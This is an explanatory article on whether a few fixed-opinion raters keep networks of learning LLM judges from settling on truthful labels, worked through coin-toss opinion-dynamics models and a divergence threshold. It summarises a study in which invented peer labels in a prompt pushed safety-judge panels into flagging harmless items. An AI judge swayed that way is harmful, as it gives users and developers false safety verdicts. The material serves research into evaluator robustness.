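# Do a few fixed-opinion AI evaluators stop a network of learning AI raters from converging on truthful labels?

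## What does the question ask, and what is a network of AI raters?

An AI rater is a model that labels, scores or ranks outputs, for example by marking an answer correct or incorrect. Most AI raters today are large language models, which researchers usually call LLM judges. According to *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), a judge needs a task, responses to evaluate and a rubric, or grading scheme. The responses often come from other models, but the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also covers annotators, which label text that no model wrote, for example to build a dataset.

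Developers now connect AI raters by showing one rater the labels of others or training it on those labels, so one rater's mistakes can spread to the rest. In some mathematical models of how people judge the news, one person who never changes their mind is enough to keep a whole network of persuadable learners from settling on the truth. The question is whether a few AI raters with fixed opinions would do the same to a network of AI raters that learn. Because the theory concerns people and newspapers, the answer for AI raters needs separate argument and evidence.

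### Where AI raters work

AI raters are commonly used in panels. A single judge has biases, for instance towards longer answers, so researchers collect verdicts from several models and take the majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces the practice to the hope that models from different providers make different mistakes, but disputes that they do. Panel sizes vary a lot. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends three or four models from different families for checking answers to reasoning problems, while Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, pooled 38 judges on one benchmark and 174 reward models (models that output a score) on another. Some systems that screen for unsafe content also combine several models' votes.

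A rater has more influence when it is used in training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, and a judge checks it against each criterion of a rubric. Each criterion has a weight. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total (*EvoRubrics*, 2026), and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on medical and scientific questions under five different judges, and changing the judge alone produced a substantial spread in the resulting scores.

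A model trained on this kind of feedback already handles all the traffic of WeChat Search's AI answering service, tens of millions of requests a day, according to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026).

### How one rater's label reaches another

A developer can include one rater's label in another rater's prompt. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, measured the effect of doing this. Six open-weight models first judged alone whether an item was unsafe. Each then judged it again after reading six lines from invented peers, who either asserted the wrong label or, as a control, abstained. The average model wrongly flagged harmless items as unsafe 56.5% of the time when the peers abstained and 87.5% of the time when they gave the wrong label. The false-alarm rate of the panel's majority vote rose from 43% to 100%. For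 example, all six models called "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when judging alone and unsafe after reading the peers' wrong labels.

Those peers were lines of text that Hu and Qu had written, not the votes of the other five models, and the experiment stopped after one round of influence. It shows that a label can change a rater's answer, but it did not test how a network's labels change when raters keep influencing each other.

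The labels in a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts even when they concern other items. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers under evaluation the same and changed only the balance of "Yes" and "No" among the judge's worked examples. Too many "Yes" examples inflated the measured accuracy on one question-answering benchmark by 26.8 points, while an equal surplus of "No" examples did not cause a similar error. Judges also differ in how they react to the same kind of information. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), showing judges the peer messages behind an answer raised some judges' ratings of that same answer and lowered others'.

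The other route is through training data. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes JudgeLM-100K, a dataset designed for training judges, in which GPT-4 scored 100,000 pairs of responses. An open judge called EasyJudge learned from about 15,000 GPT-4 judgments, according to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which developers collect prompts and responses, have a strong "teacher" model write scores with reasons, and train a smaller "student" model on the result. They then check the student against human labels, because it inherits the teacher's biases. A model can also rate material for its own successors. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude ranks possible responses, and that the company can use these rankings to train future versions of Claude.

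The two routes differ in how long the influence lasts. A label in a prompt affects the verdicts the rater gives with that prompt in its input, while a label in training data changes the rater's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so may affect every later verdict. Influence through training data is also slower and often runs one way. EasyJudge, for example, learned from GPT-4 without influencing it in return. A feedback loop forms only when labels eventually return to the model line that produced them.

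### Beliefs, evidence and links

Mathematical models usually represent a rater's opinion as a probability, which allows for opinions between a plain yes and a plain no. A probability of 0.5 for "this answer is correct" means the rater leans neither way, 0.9 is a fairly firm yes, 0 is a certain no, and 1 is a certain yes.

Bayes's rule governs how such a number should change when evidence comes in. Suppose a rater starts at 0.5, and an automatic check passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The answer passes. The rater's new probability is the share of passes that come from correct answers:

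(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Odds make the arithmetic easier. A pass is three times as likely for a correct answer as for an incorrect one, so each pass multiplies the odds by three. One pass moves them from 1:1 to 3:1, and a second, independent pass moves them to 9:1, a probability of 0.9. Independence matters once raters share results, because if two neighbours report the same check and the rater multiplies twice, it ends up more confident than the evidence allows. No finite amount of evidence shifts a certainty. Odds of zero, for example, stay at zero whatever the multiplier.

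The result of such a check is outside evidence, meaning information about the truth that does not come from other raters. A learning rater changes its opinion in response to outside evidence, other raters' labels, or both. A fixed rater never changes its opinion.

DynamicRubric, the system behind the WeChat model, shows why a learning rater needs outside evidence. One part of the system writes grading criteria and earns a reward when those criteria split the policy's answers into passes and fails. But swapping the passes and fails would earn the same reward and reverse the ranking. The designers therefore add lists of answers that are already ranked.

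Language models do not come with a clear probability for every claim, which complicates applying the theory. The closest observable measure is the probability a model assigns to each possible verdict as its next piece of text. Hu and Qu recorded these probabilities but warned that they are not "a direct readout of hidden belief".

A network consists of nodes, here the raters, and links between them. Two linked raters are neighbours, and a rater's degree is the number of neighbours it has. In a complete network, every rater is a neighbour of every other. In a connected network, a chain of links joins any two raters, so an opinion can in principle reach everyone. The media-bias models mostly let influence run both ways along a link, except that fixed members influence others without responding. One-way links are normal among AI raters, such as those from GPT-4 to the judges that learned from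 its labels.

### Agreeing, settling and being right

These models were first used to describe how people judge media bias. Low and Melatos (2021), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies and opponents*, simulated readers who judge a newspaper's political slant from its editorials and from the views of their political allies and opponents. Tosses of a biased coin represented the editorials. Bu and Melatos (2023), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies and opponents*, added partisans, who never change their minds and whom other authors call zealots or stubborn agents. Horstman, Melatos and Farokhi (2025), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies*, then derived a formula for when partisans lead the other readers to a false view and when they prevent those readers from reaching any stable view.

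"Converging on truthful labels" could mean that the learners agree with each other (consensus), that each settles on an opinion that no longer changes, or that they are right. Horstman and colleagues call settling "asymptotic learning" and state that it implies neither correctness nor agreement, so a learner can "learn" a falsehood in their sense of the word. In their survey of the field, *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, the economists Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010) similarly treat whether people come to agree, whether incorrect beliefs die out, and whether prominent people or media outlets can manipulate the rest as separate questions with different answers.

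Two allies can agree long before they settle. In one of Low and Melatos's simulations, a pair held practically the same opinion after 9 coin tosses but remained unsure for most of the 1,543 tosses they took to settle.

AI raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, which is easy to overlook. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model edited grading rubrics to make them clearer. Five judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with human labellers. (Human labels are only a stand-in for the truth, though on many tasks there is nothing better.) *LLMs as a Jury* gives a reason to expect this result, which is that separately trained models can share a misconception, and then even a unanimous panel is confidently wrong.

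Combining the three properties leaves four outcomes worth naming.

| Outcome | Do the learners agree? | Do they settle? | Are they right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling on the truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capture by the fixed raters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turbulent nonconvergence | Sometimes | No | Some of the time, at best |
| Lasting disagreement | No | Yes | Some of them, at best |

A pair of allies with no partisan settles on the truth. Low and Melatos simulated 10,000 such pairs, each with new coin tosses and starting opinions, and every pair correctly inferred the coin's bias. Capture means that the learners settle on the fixed raters' false opinion.

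Turbulent nonconvergence means that learners' beliefs waver endlessly, and Bu and Melatos found that a single partisan can cause it in a network of allies. Horstman and colleagues describe learners that waver in unison, so someone who looked at the network only once could see perfect agreement, possibly even on the truth, and miss the wavering. Because simulations are finite, they need a practical test for turbulence. Low and Melatos count a learner as settled once no part of its belief moves by as much as 1% of the belief's peak over the next 99 tosses, and they call a network turbulent if any learner fails to settle within the run, typically 10,000 tosses. This test could mistake a learner that settles very slowly for one that never settles, which is one reason a formula is also useful.

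In the models, lasting disagreement generally requires opponents, which are members that move away from each other's opinions. Low and Melatos simulated 100,000 pairs of opponents, and no pair ended in agreement. Usually one member settled on the truth and the other on a falsehood, and in those cases the mistaken one settled first about 96% of the time. Horstman and colleagues prove that connected learners who are all allies cannot settle on opposite certainties, because averaging with a neighbour that is certain of the opposite moves a learner off its own certainty at the next step. Developers are unlikely to build raters that move away from each other's labels, so the more likely source of lasting disagreement among AI raters is probably a lack of connection between groups, where neither group sees or trains on the other's labels.

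### What could fix an AI rater's opinion

Bu and Melatos describe human partisans as either unaware that they are stubborn or stubborn on purpose, like political trolls. An AI rater's opinion can be fixed for more ordinary reasons.

A fixed-opinion evaluator may have frozen weights. In the training experiments of *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one kind of reward comes from a judge model and a small classifier that both stay fixed while the policy changes. In DynamicRubric, the component that writes the criteria keeps training, while the verifier that applies them stays frozen. But a rater with frozen weights can still change its opinion. Nobody retrained Hu and Qu's six models between the two rounds, and their verdicts still changed once wrong labels appeared in the prompt. Freezing protects a rater from influence through training data, but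 a label in the prompt can still influence it unless the rater never sees the label or disregards it.

Rigid instructions can have much the same effect as frozen weights. *EvoRubrics* notes that rubrics often stay fixed throughout training. A judge that must apply such a rubric exactly will repeat the rubric's mistakes until the rubric changes, no matter how much evidence accumulates against it.

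The third possibility is a bias that training does not remove. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve kinds of bias and found them widespread even among strong judges. Bias was much weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an overall score of 10.2) than in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (35.2), which suggests that developers can at least reduce it. Even one biased judge can change a panel's result. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a panel with one judge from the same model family as one of the candidates disagreed with a balanced panel of four in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. But a bias is a tendency, not an opinion about every item, so a biased judge is a fixed rater in the theory's sense only on items where the bias decides the verdict whatever the evidence.

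## What does a single fixed rater do to a network of learners?

In Bu and Melatos's simulations, one fixed agent stops 99 learners from ever settling, but they are still close to the truth most of the time. Both results follow from a rule that every learner applies once per coin toss.

### The two-step rule

The learners try to infer the coin's true bias θ₀, the probability that it lands heads. They consider 21 candidate values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Each learner i assigns a belief xᵢ(θ) to each candidate θ, and its beliefs sum to 1.

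In the first step, all the agents see the same toss and each learner applies Bayes's rule:

x′ᵢ(θ) = P(toss | θ) · xᵢ(θ) / [sum of P(toss | φ) · xᵢ(φ) over all candidates φ]

P(toss | θ) is θ if the coin landed heads and 1 − θ if it landed tails. The denominator only keeps the total at 1.

In the second step, each learner moves towards its neighbours:

new xᵢ(θ) = x′ᵢ(θ) + μ · [average of the neighbours' x′(θ) − x′ᵢ(θ)]

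The peer weight μ sets how far a learner moves towards its neighbours' average opinion. At μ = 0.25, the value in most of the simulations, it moves a quarter of the way. Low and Melatos, who devised the rule, cap μ at 0.5. Above that, two allies would overshoot each other, so the one that had been more confident in a value would become the less confident of the two.

The second step averages the learners' beliefs without using Bayes's rule. One advantage is that learners do not count the same toss twice. If two of them saw it and drew the same conclusion, the average of their beliefs is still that conclusion. Because all the learners watched the same coin, 99 who agree hold no more outside evidence than one does.

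A fixed agent puts practically all its belief on one value, θₚ, and keeps it there. The program runs both steps on the fixed agent, as it does on every other agent, but resets its belief to the starting value after each step. The learners still include that belief in their averages.

The complete rule also replaces any negative belief with zero and rescales the rest. Only opponents can produce negative beliefs, so, as Horstman and colleagues point out, this operation does nothing in a network of allies. This will matter for the later question of whether a learner can lose all belief in the truth.

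### Three tosses by hand

Suppose the coin's bias is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the truth is 0.6. With only two candidates, a learner's belief can be described by one number, p, the probability it assigns to the false value, 0.4. The learner starts at p = 0.5, while a fixed agent is certain the bias is 0.4. The peer weight is 0.25, and the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails.

Take one learner and one fixed agent. Heads is less likely under 0.4 than under 0.6, so Bayes's rule lowers p:

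(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4

The learner then moves a quarter of the way towards its only neighbour, whose belief in the false value is 1:

0.4 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.55

Although the toss favoured the truth, the learner ended the step believing more in the falsehood than before. A second heads lowers p to 0.45, but the fixed agent then raises it to 0.59. The third toss is tails, which favours the false value, so the toss and the fixed agent both raise p, and it reaches 0.76.

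In a complete network of 99 identical learners and the same fixed agent, each learner has 99 neighbours. Of these, 98 are learners with exactly its own opinion, so they do not change its opinion. The fixed agent's share of the average is 1/99, so a learner moves only 0.25/99, or about a quarter of one per cent, of the way to the fixed opinion in each step.

| Belief in the false value | One learner, one fixed agent | 99 learners, one fixed agent | No fixed agent |
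|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After heads | 0.55 | 0.402 | 0.4 |
| After heads again | 0.59 | 0.311 | 0.308 |
| After tails | 0.76 | 0.405 | 0.4 |

Over three tosses, the large network behaves almost the same as one without a fixed agent, but the two differ over a long run. Without a fixed agent, a majority of heads drives p towards zero with no lower limit, and the learner's opinion becomes increasingly hard to change. A fixed agent keeps p above a certain level. According to a formula from Horstman and colleagues, one more heads leaves a lone learner's opinion unchanged when p equals μ / (1 − Λ), where Λ is the probability of heads under the false value divided by its probability under the true one. Here Λ is 0.4/0.6, and the formula gives 0.75. A lone learner paired with a fixed agent would therefore remain 75% convinced of the falsehood even if the coin landed heads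 forever.

In the network of 99 learners, the pull is 99 times weaker, and the floor on belief in the false value is lower by the same factor, at about 0.76%. Later tosses can still build on that small remaining belief. Each tails multiplies the odds of the false value by 1.5, and eleven tails in a row would make the learners favour the false value even if they started from their firmest belief in the truth.

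The same arithmetic shows why the learners cannot settle on the truth. If all 99 were certain of it, the fixed agent would move each of them a quarter of one per cent away at the next step, and any pull, however small, would stop them from staying certain. They could stay certain of the falsehood, because nobody in the network would disagree and no toss can change the belief of a learner who is already certain. Whether they ever reach that point depends on a threshold that Horstman and colleagues derived, which the next section covers.

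### The main simulation

Bu and Melatos ran the full model, with its 21 candidates, on a complete network of 100 agents. The coin's true bias was 0.6, but the one fixed agent was certain it was 0.3. The 99 learners began with random opinions, some vague and some fairly definite.

The learners agreed with each other within about 10 steps. In a complete network of this size with μ = 0.25, each round of averaging shrinks the gap between any two learners by about a quarter, so only about 5% of the gap remains after ten rounds. At step 14 the fixed agent had still had little effect, and the average belief of all 99 learners (each learner's mean of the candidate values, weighted by its belief in each) was about 0.58.

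After roughly 2,000 tosses, the learners had ruled out every value except 0.6 and 0.3. They wavered between these two in unison for the remaining 8,000 steps of the run. During those steps, their average belief was within 2.5% of the truth about 86% of the time. It was equally close to the fixed opinion about 0.04% of the time, or roughly three steps. For the other 14%, it was near neither.

*Influence of networked partisans on perceptions of media bias*, a later conference abstract by Bu, describes the agents' beliefs as oscillating between the true bias and the partisan's belief. The beliefs did move between those two values, but they spent most of the time near the true one. For 90% of those 8,000 steps, the learners' average belief was 0.56 or higher. With only two values remaining, 0.56 corresponds to a belief of about 87% in the truth. Learners asked at random moments which value they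 favoured would have answered correctly at least nine times in ten.

So a network can fail to settle and still be right nearly all the time, but because of the fixed agent, it can't be relied on to be right at any particular moment. At step 2,400, for instance, the network looked captured, with a typical learner putting 91% of its belief on 0.3 and 9% on 0.6.

The coin tosses cause lapses like that one. With 0.3 as the false value, each tails multiplies the odds of that value by 1.75, and the learners' belief in it never falls below about 0.5%. Nine tails in a row are then enough to tip them from the true value to the false one. A coin with a bias of 0.6 produces a run of nine tails once or twice in 10,000 tosses, and looser clusters of tails can have the same effect. Bu and Melatos confirmed the coin's role by rerunning the same network with different starting opinions and the same tosses.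 The reruns became practically identical within 500 steps. When Bu and Melatos changed the tosses instead, the runs stayed different for as long as the two tracked them.

The learners quickly move away from the falsehood because of an asymmetry in the second step. A fixed agent's pull is proportional to how much the learners disagree with it, so the pull fades to nothing near the falsehood, while most coin tosses still favour the truth. The pull is strongest near the truth, but even there it is small and the coin tosses counteract it.

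The outcome is much worse without a coin. Bu and Melatos contrast their model with the voter model, a standard model in physics in which agents have no outside evidence and copy a random neighbour. In the versions they cite, a single zealot eventually converts everyone, and the network then stays that way. The coin tosses in their own model prevent this, but they also keep the learners from settling.

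The percentages above come from one run, which Bu and Melatos chose as representative. They report similar behaviour for other true biases and other fixed opinions, except when the coin always lands tails or always lands heads. In that case the learners do settle, after 136 tosses in the example given, with about 99.5% of their belief on the truth and the other 0.5% on the fixed agent's value.

One fixed agent is enough to keep the learners from settling on the truth in a network of any size, but it should do less damage in a larger one. By the formula for the floor, a single fixed agent among 999 learners would leave each of them with a residual belief in the falsehood of about 0.05%, a tenth of the figure for 99 learners, and their lapses should be much rarer.

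### How long an opinion lasts

Since the learners never settle, Bu and Melatos measure how long they pause. A dwell interval is a stretch, of any length, in which a learner's belief stays within the 1% tolerance of the test for settling. In a run of a million tosses with one fixed agent they counted 80,698 of these intervals. The average lasted 5.4 steps, 90% lasted 13 steps or fewer, and intervals longer than 50 steps were rare. (Settling requires 99.)

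Dwell intervals covered 43.5% of that run, and the paper classes the other 56.5% as turbulent. This is consistent with learners being near the truth 86% of the time, because the two measures have different tolerances. A learner counts as near the truth with up to 5% of its belief on the falsehood, and its belief can move a good deal within that margin. Movements this small probably account for much of what the paper calls turbulence.

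The rest of the results concern the fixed share f, the fraction of agents that are fixed. If one agent in a hundred is fixed, f = 0.01.

At f = 0.1, ten fixed agents who all believe in 0.3 face 90 learners. The learners still spend roughly ten times as many dwell steps at the truth as at the falsehood, but their average dwell interval lasts only 2.65 steps, about half as long as with one fixed agent. Bu and Melatos state that dwell times grow with the fixed share, which is true over most of the range but not here. The 1% tolerance used to define a dwell interval probably explains the dip. With one fixed agent, learners at their most confident have about 0.5% of their belief on the falsehood, and a single tails moves them by less than one percentage point, which does not end a dwell interval. With ten, they have at least about 5% on the falsehood, and a single tails moves them by almost six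 points, enough to end the interval. The shorter intervals therefore don't show that the learners favor the truth less.

At f = 0.5, half the network is fixed on the same falsehood, but it still cannot keep the learners there. A run of 10,000 steps contains 208 dwell intervals, which average about 14 steps each and cover 2,997 steps in total. The learners spend the other 70% of the run in turbulence.

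Dwell times start to rise steeply near f = 0.6. The learners have a recorded belief of 1 in the fixed opinion in 97% of the dwell intervals there, against 4% at f = 0.1. They also pause with average beliefs of about 0.50 and 0.55. These pauses seem to lean towards the truth, although Bu and Melatos interpret them as leaning towards the falsehood. If all of a learner's belief is on 0.3 (the falsehood) and 0.6 (the truth), an even split gives an average of 0.45, and an average of 0.50 means that two-thirds of the belief is on the truth. Learners at f = 0.6 seem to have long spells of near-certainty in the falsehood and also spells in which they moderately favour the truth.

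At f = 0.9 the learners stop wavering almost immediately. A typical run has four dwell intervals, which cover 9,952 of its 10,000 steps. The ten remaining learners never dwell at the truth, though they see every toss. In this set-up, such capture takes a large majority of fixed agents. Bu and Melatos put the change from wavering to capture at a fixed share of about 0.8, for this coin and this peer weight.

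Going by these figures, a few fixed agents make the learners unreliable but not wrong on average, and only a large bloc can make them reliably wrong. Across a wide range of shares in between, the learners are neither steady nor mostly right, and their opinions at any one time do little to predict their opinions fifty tosses later.

### Does belief in the truth really reach zero?

Bu and Melatos attribute the outcome at f = 0.9 to the learners' belief in the true value reaching zero, after which no number of heads could restore it. If they are right, a learner whose belief has reached zero will not recover it even if all the fixed agents later leave the network.

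When everyone is an ally, a positive belief in 0.6 cannot fall to exactly zero in a finite number of tosses. A coin with a bias of 0.6 can land either way, so the first step multiplies that belief by a positive number. The second step keeps at least a positive fraction, 1 − μ, of the result and adds whatever the neighbours contribute. The model sets only negative beliefs to zero, and none arise when everyone is an ally.

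The remaining possibility is rounding by the computer. Bu and Melatos wrote their simulation in Python with the NumPy library, which stores numbers in double precision by default. The smallest positive number in that format is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and anything much smaller is rounded to zero. A belief that keeps shrinking will eventually reach zero, and after that the program cannot raise it again.

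But belief in the truth takes a long time to shrink that far. Consider learners at f = 0.9 who are almost certain of the falsehood. Heads doubles their small belief in the truth (0.6/0.3) and tails multiplies it by 0.57 (0.4/0.7), so with six heads to every four tails, the belief typically grows by a factor of 1.21 per toss. The averaging then multiplies it by 1 − 0.25 × 90/99, or 0.77, because 90 of each learner's 99 neighbours are fixed agents. Together, the two steps multiply the belief by 0.94, a fall of about 6% per step. At that rate, it would take about 11,000 steps for the computer to round the belief to zero, slightly longer than the whole run of 10,000. A few runs with unlucky tosses would reach zero before the end, but most would finish with a tiny belief in the truth that is still above zero.

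The program could record a belief of exactly 1 in the falsehood while the belief in the truth was still positive. Double precision holds about 16 significant digits, so at this rate the program would round the belief in the falsehood up to 1 after fewer than 600 steps, but it would still store the tiny belief in the truth as a separate number. Bu and Melatos report that a complete run takes about 0.7 seconds on a laptop, so anyone with the code could check the stored belief in the truth directly.

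On this estimate, the capture at f = 0.9 is real, but the explanation for it is slightly off. Belief in the truth fails to recover because the fixed agents reduce it faster than the coin tosses restore it, not because it hit zero, and the same would happen on a computer with unlimited precision. The distinction matters if the fixed agents are later removed. A tiny positive belief in the truth would then grow by about 21% per toss and recover, after thousands of tosses if it is small enough, while a belief stored as zero would never recover.

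It also matters near f = 0.6. The same calculation for 60 fixed agents shows that a small belief in the truth grows by nearly 3% per step on average, so learners can look captured for a long time and still recover. Rounding to zero would make that temporary state permanent, but this should almost never happen with double precision, because the belief would have to fall by hundreds of orders of magnitude while tending to grow.

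Exact zeros do arise in one case. The grid includes the candidate 0, a coin that never lands heads, and a single heads rules it out. Bu and Melatos tested this by showing the learners 500 tails in a row and then one heads. Before the heads, the fixed agent had hardly influenced the learners. Nearly all their belief was on 0, with the small remainder on the fixed agent's 0.3. After the heads, they were practically certain of 0.3, because it was the only other candidate with any weight left.

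### Fixed agents that disagree

So far all the fixed agents have held the same opinion. Bu and Melatos also simulated what they call dueling partisans, with one group fixed on 0.3, the other on 0.9, and the truth still at 0.6. This setup tests whether errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel.

With one fixed agent on each side and 98 learners, the learners divided their belief among three values and usually favoured the true one. But in a stretch of 500 steps, a typical learner's belief in the truth fell below 0.8 eight times and below 0.6 twice, once in favour of each fixed opinion. Dwell intervals were shorter than with two fixed agents who agreed. When the learners come close to one fixed opinion, the agent who holds it stops influencing them, while the other agent's influence grows stronger.

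The same pattern appears in larger groups. The table shows three ways of dividing 40 fixed agents among opinions in a group of 100, with the number of dwell intervals that Bu and Melatos counted near each fixed opinion.

| Fixed on 0.3 | Fixed on 0.9 | Dwell intervals near 0.3 | Dwell intervals near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1,774 | 1,690 |
| 30 | 10 | 2,796 | 1,162 |
| 39 | 1 | 2,547 | 170 |

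Learners split their dwell intervals between the groups of fixed agents roughly in proportion to group size. A group with three-quarters of the fixed agents gets about 70% of the intervals. Even one dissenter clearly reduces stability. With 39 agents against one, the average dwell interval lasts 3.4 steps, about a third as long as when all 40 agree. An even split shortens it only a little further, to 2.1 steps.

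The more striking claim is that the learners in these runs no longer believe in the truth. Bu and Melatos again attribute this to a belief of zero, which is open to the doubts above. The result also seems odd at first, because 40 fixed agents who disagree eliminate belief in the truth here, while 50 who agree on 0.3 do not. The values Bu and Melatos chose may be part of the reason. A learner who is equally confident in biases of 0.3 and 0.9 expects heads 60% of the time, as does a learner who knows that the bias is 0.6. While belief is evenly divided between the two false values, the tosses therefore give the true value no advantage over the pair, and the fixed agents continue to reduce belief in it. In practice the learners swing from one false value to the other, which restores some of the advantage, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A run with fixed opinions of 0.3 and 0.7 would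 help separate the two explanations.

### Learners that lean instead of wavering

The wavering depends partly on how the model represents opinions. *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media* (Chen, Farokhi and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, reports a steadier result from a variant that replaces the grid of candidates with bell curves whose centres can move. Each new observation shifts a learner's curves part of the way towards it, and contact with neighbours then shifts them again. Every round of contact also adds a little uncertainty, so learners never become certain and, in the long run, give each new observation the same weight.

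Under these conditions, the learners' average opinion converges to a point between the truth and the fixed opinion. For one learner and one fixed agent the formula of Chen and colleagues reduces to

long-run average = [g · θ₀ + (1 − g) · k · θₚ] / [g + (1 − g) · k]

where g is how far the learner moves towards each new observation and k is how far it moves towards the fixed agent. The opinion still jitters from one observation to the next, but it jitters around this point, and the learner is off by the same amount on average for ever. A score from such a rater would have a constant bias. A yes-or-no label might be unaffected, if the bias is too small to carry the opinion across the dividing line.

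Opposite errors can cancel here because the formula is a weighted average. If a second fixed agent were equally far from the truth on the other side and had the same influence on the learner, the long-run average would return to the truth. In the coin model, adding such an agent makes the learners less steady.

A fixed agent pulls a learner much further from the truth when the learner's evidence is noisy. Chen and colleagues set the truth at 1 and the fixed opinion at −1, and compared observations with variances of 0.1 and 1. With their other settings and a link of middling strength (k = 0.3), the formula puts the single learner at about 0.69 when observations are precise and about 0.10, just above neutral, when they are noisy. The fixed agent pulls equally hard in both cases, but a learner with noisy observations has good reason to respond less to each one, so the fixed opinion has relatively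 more influence.

Their simulation of a whole network, with 50 agents and a fixed agent linked to half of the others, showed the same pattern. The learners identified the true value reasonably well despite the fixed agent when their observations were precise, but some of them could not when the observations were noisy.

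## When do the learners settle on a falsehood, and when do they never settle?

Once a fixed agent denies the truth, the learners either eventually settle on the fixed agent's opinion or waver for ever. Horstman and colleagues derived a condition that separates the two outcomes by comparing how fast coin tosses build up belief in the truth with how fast the fixed agents reduce it. The condition implies that fixed agents who are slightly wrong can bring the learners to their opinion while making up only a few per cent of the network, whereas fixed agents who are badly wrong need a large majority or can't do it at all. The simulations with a fixed opinion of 0.3 could not show this difference.

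### Where learners can come to rest

To settle, a learner needs an opinion that neither heads nor tails will change. If it considers only two values, the truth and the falsehood, it must be completely certain of one of them. A less certain opinion can stay the same while the coin keeps landing the same way, as the lone learner's 75% belief in the falsehood did during a run of heads, but it changes when the coin lands the other way.

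The fixed agent's influence keeps the learners from becoming certain of the truth, so they can settle only by becoming certain of the falsehood. Connected learners can settle there only if all of them do. Horstman and colleagues add that if two fixed agents disagree with each other, the learners never settle, however many fixed agents are on each side.

For learners to settle on the falsehood, the false consensus must be stable as well as a resting point. It is stable if learners who are nearly certain of the falsehood tend to become more certain. If they tend to become less certain instead, it is unstable and they waver.

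### The derivation

Suppose that all the learners are almost certain of the falsehood, and each has only a small belief q left in the truth. When the coin lands, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of the truth by

R = P(toss | true value) / P(toss | false value)

If the true probability of heads is 0.6 and the false one is 0.3, R is 2 for heads and 0.57 for tails. When q is tiny, odds and probability are nearly equal, so a toss multiplies q by approximately R. Ignoring the difference is called linearising, and it simplifies the rest of the analysis.

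Next, the learners average with their neighbours. In a complete network, the other learners hold the same opinion and change nothing. The fixed agents have no belief in the truth at all, so if they make up a share λp of a learner's neighbours, the learner loses a fraction μλp of the belief it had left:

new q = (1 − μλp) · R · q

After many tosses, q equals its starting value times a long product of such factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over a long run the average change in log q per toss approaches

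[average of log R] + log(1 − μλp)

The coin lands heads with probability θ₀, so the average of log R is

KL(θ₀, θₚ) = θ₀ · log(θ₀ / θₚ) + (1 − θ₀) · log[(1 − θ₀) / (1 − θₚ)]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short. Belief in the truth recovers, and the false consensus is unstable, when

**KL(θ₀, θₚ) > −log(1 − μλp)**

When the left side is smaller than the right, belief in the truth dwindles and the learners settle on the falsehood. (All logarithms are natural.) The same formula gives the earlier growth rates, a rise of nearly 3% per step with 60 fixed agents and a fall of about 6% per step with 90.

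The calculation covers only learners who are already close to the falsehood. When the false consensus is stable, though, learners who start elsewhere should reach it too, because they can't settle anywhere else and an unlucky series of tosses eventually brings them near it. This can take a long time. The derivation also relies on the law of large numbers, which doesn't predict what happens in a particular short run, where a lucky series of heads can outweigh the fixed agents for a while.

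Reducing the number of candidate values from 21 to two does not change the threshold. Near the false consensus, belief in each rival value grows or shrinks at its own rate, and the true value always has the highest rate because no other value predicts the tosses as well. So if belief in the true value is shrinking, belief in every other rival is shrinking too.

### What the divergence measures

The KL divergence is the average amount by which one toss favours the truth over the falsehood, measured in log odds. For 0.6 against 0.3 it is 0.192, so a typical toss multiplies the odds of the truth by 1.21. A learner with no neighbours would need about 24 tosses to go from even odds to 100:1. For 0.6 against 0.55 it is only 0.0051, and the same learner would need about 900 tosses because the two coins behave similarly.

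The divergence plays the same role in networks without fixed agents. According to *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026), belief in a false hypothesis shrinks exponentially in these networks, at a "rejection rate" tied to the divergence. The result requires that every agent start with some belief in every hypothesis and that every agent can influence every other, directly or through others. A fixed agent violates both conditions because it assigns the truth zero probability and no other agent can influence it.

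If the learners' candidates don't include the truth, Horstman and colleagues replace the left side of the condition with the divergence of the truth from the fixed opinion minus the divergence of the truth from the learners' best alternative. Suppose the fixed opinion is 0.4, the learners' only other candidate is 0.7, and the coin's true bias is 0.6. The evidence favors 0.7 over 0.4 less strongly than it would have favored 0.6, so at μ = 0.25 the fixed share needed for capture falls from 31% to 23%.

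### What λp measures

In a complete network of n agents, λp is the number of fixed agents divided by n − 1, because every agent has n − 1 neighbours. For 100 agents, this nearly equals the fixed share f. In other networks, some learners have many fixed neighbours and others have none, so the learners near the fixed agents lose their belief in the truth first and partly regain it from those further away. λp is the rate at which the network loses that belief once this exchange has reached a steady pattern.

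Three agents in a line give a simple example. Learner A has two neighbours, a fixed agent and learner B, and B's only neighbour is A. Without any tosses, averaging soon makes B's belief in the truth 1.41 times A's. With μ = 0.25, each learner then keeps 92.7% of its belief in the truth at each step. Since 0.927 = 1 − 0.25 × 0.293, λp is 0.293.

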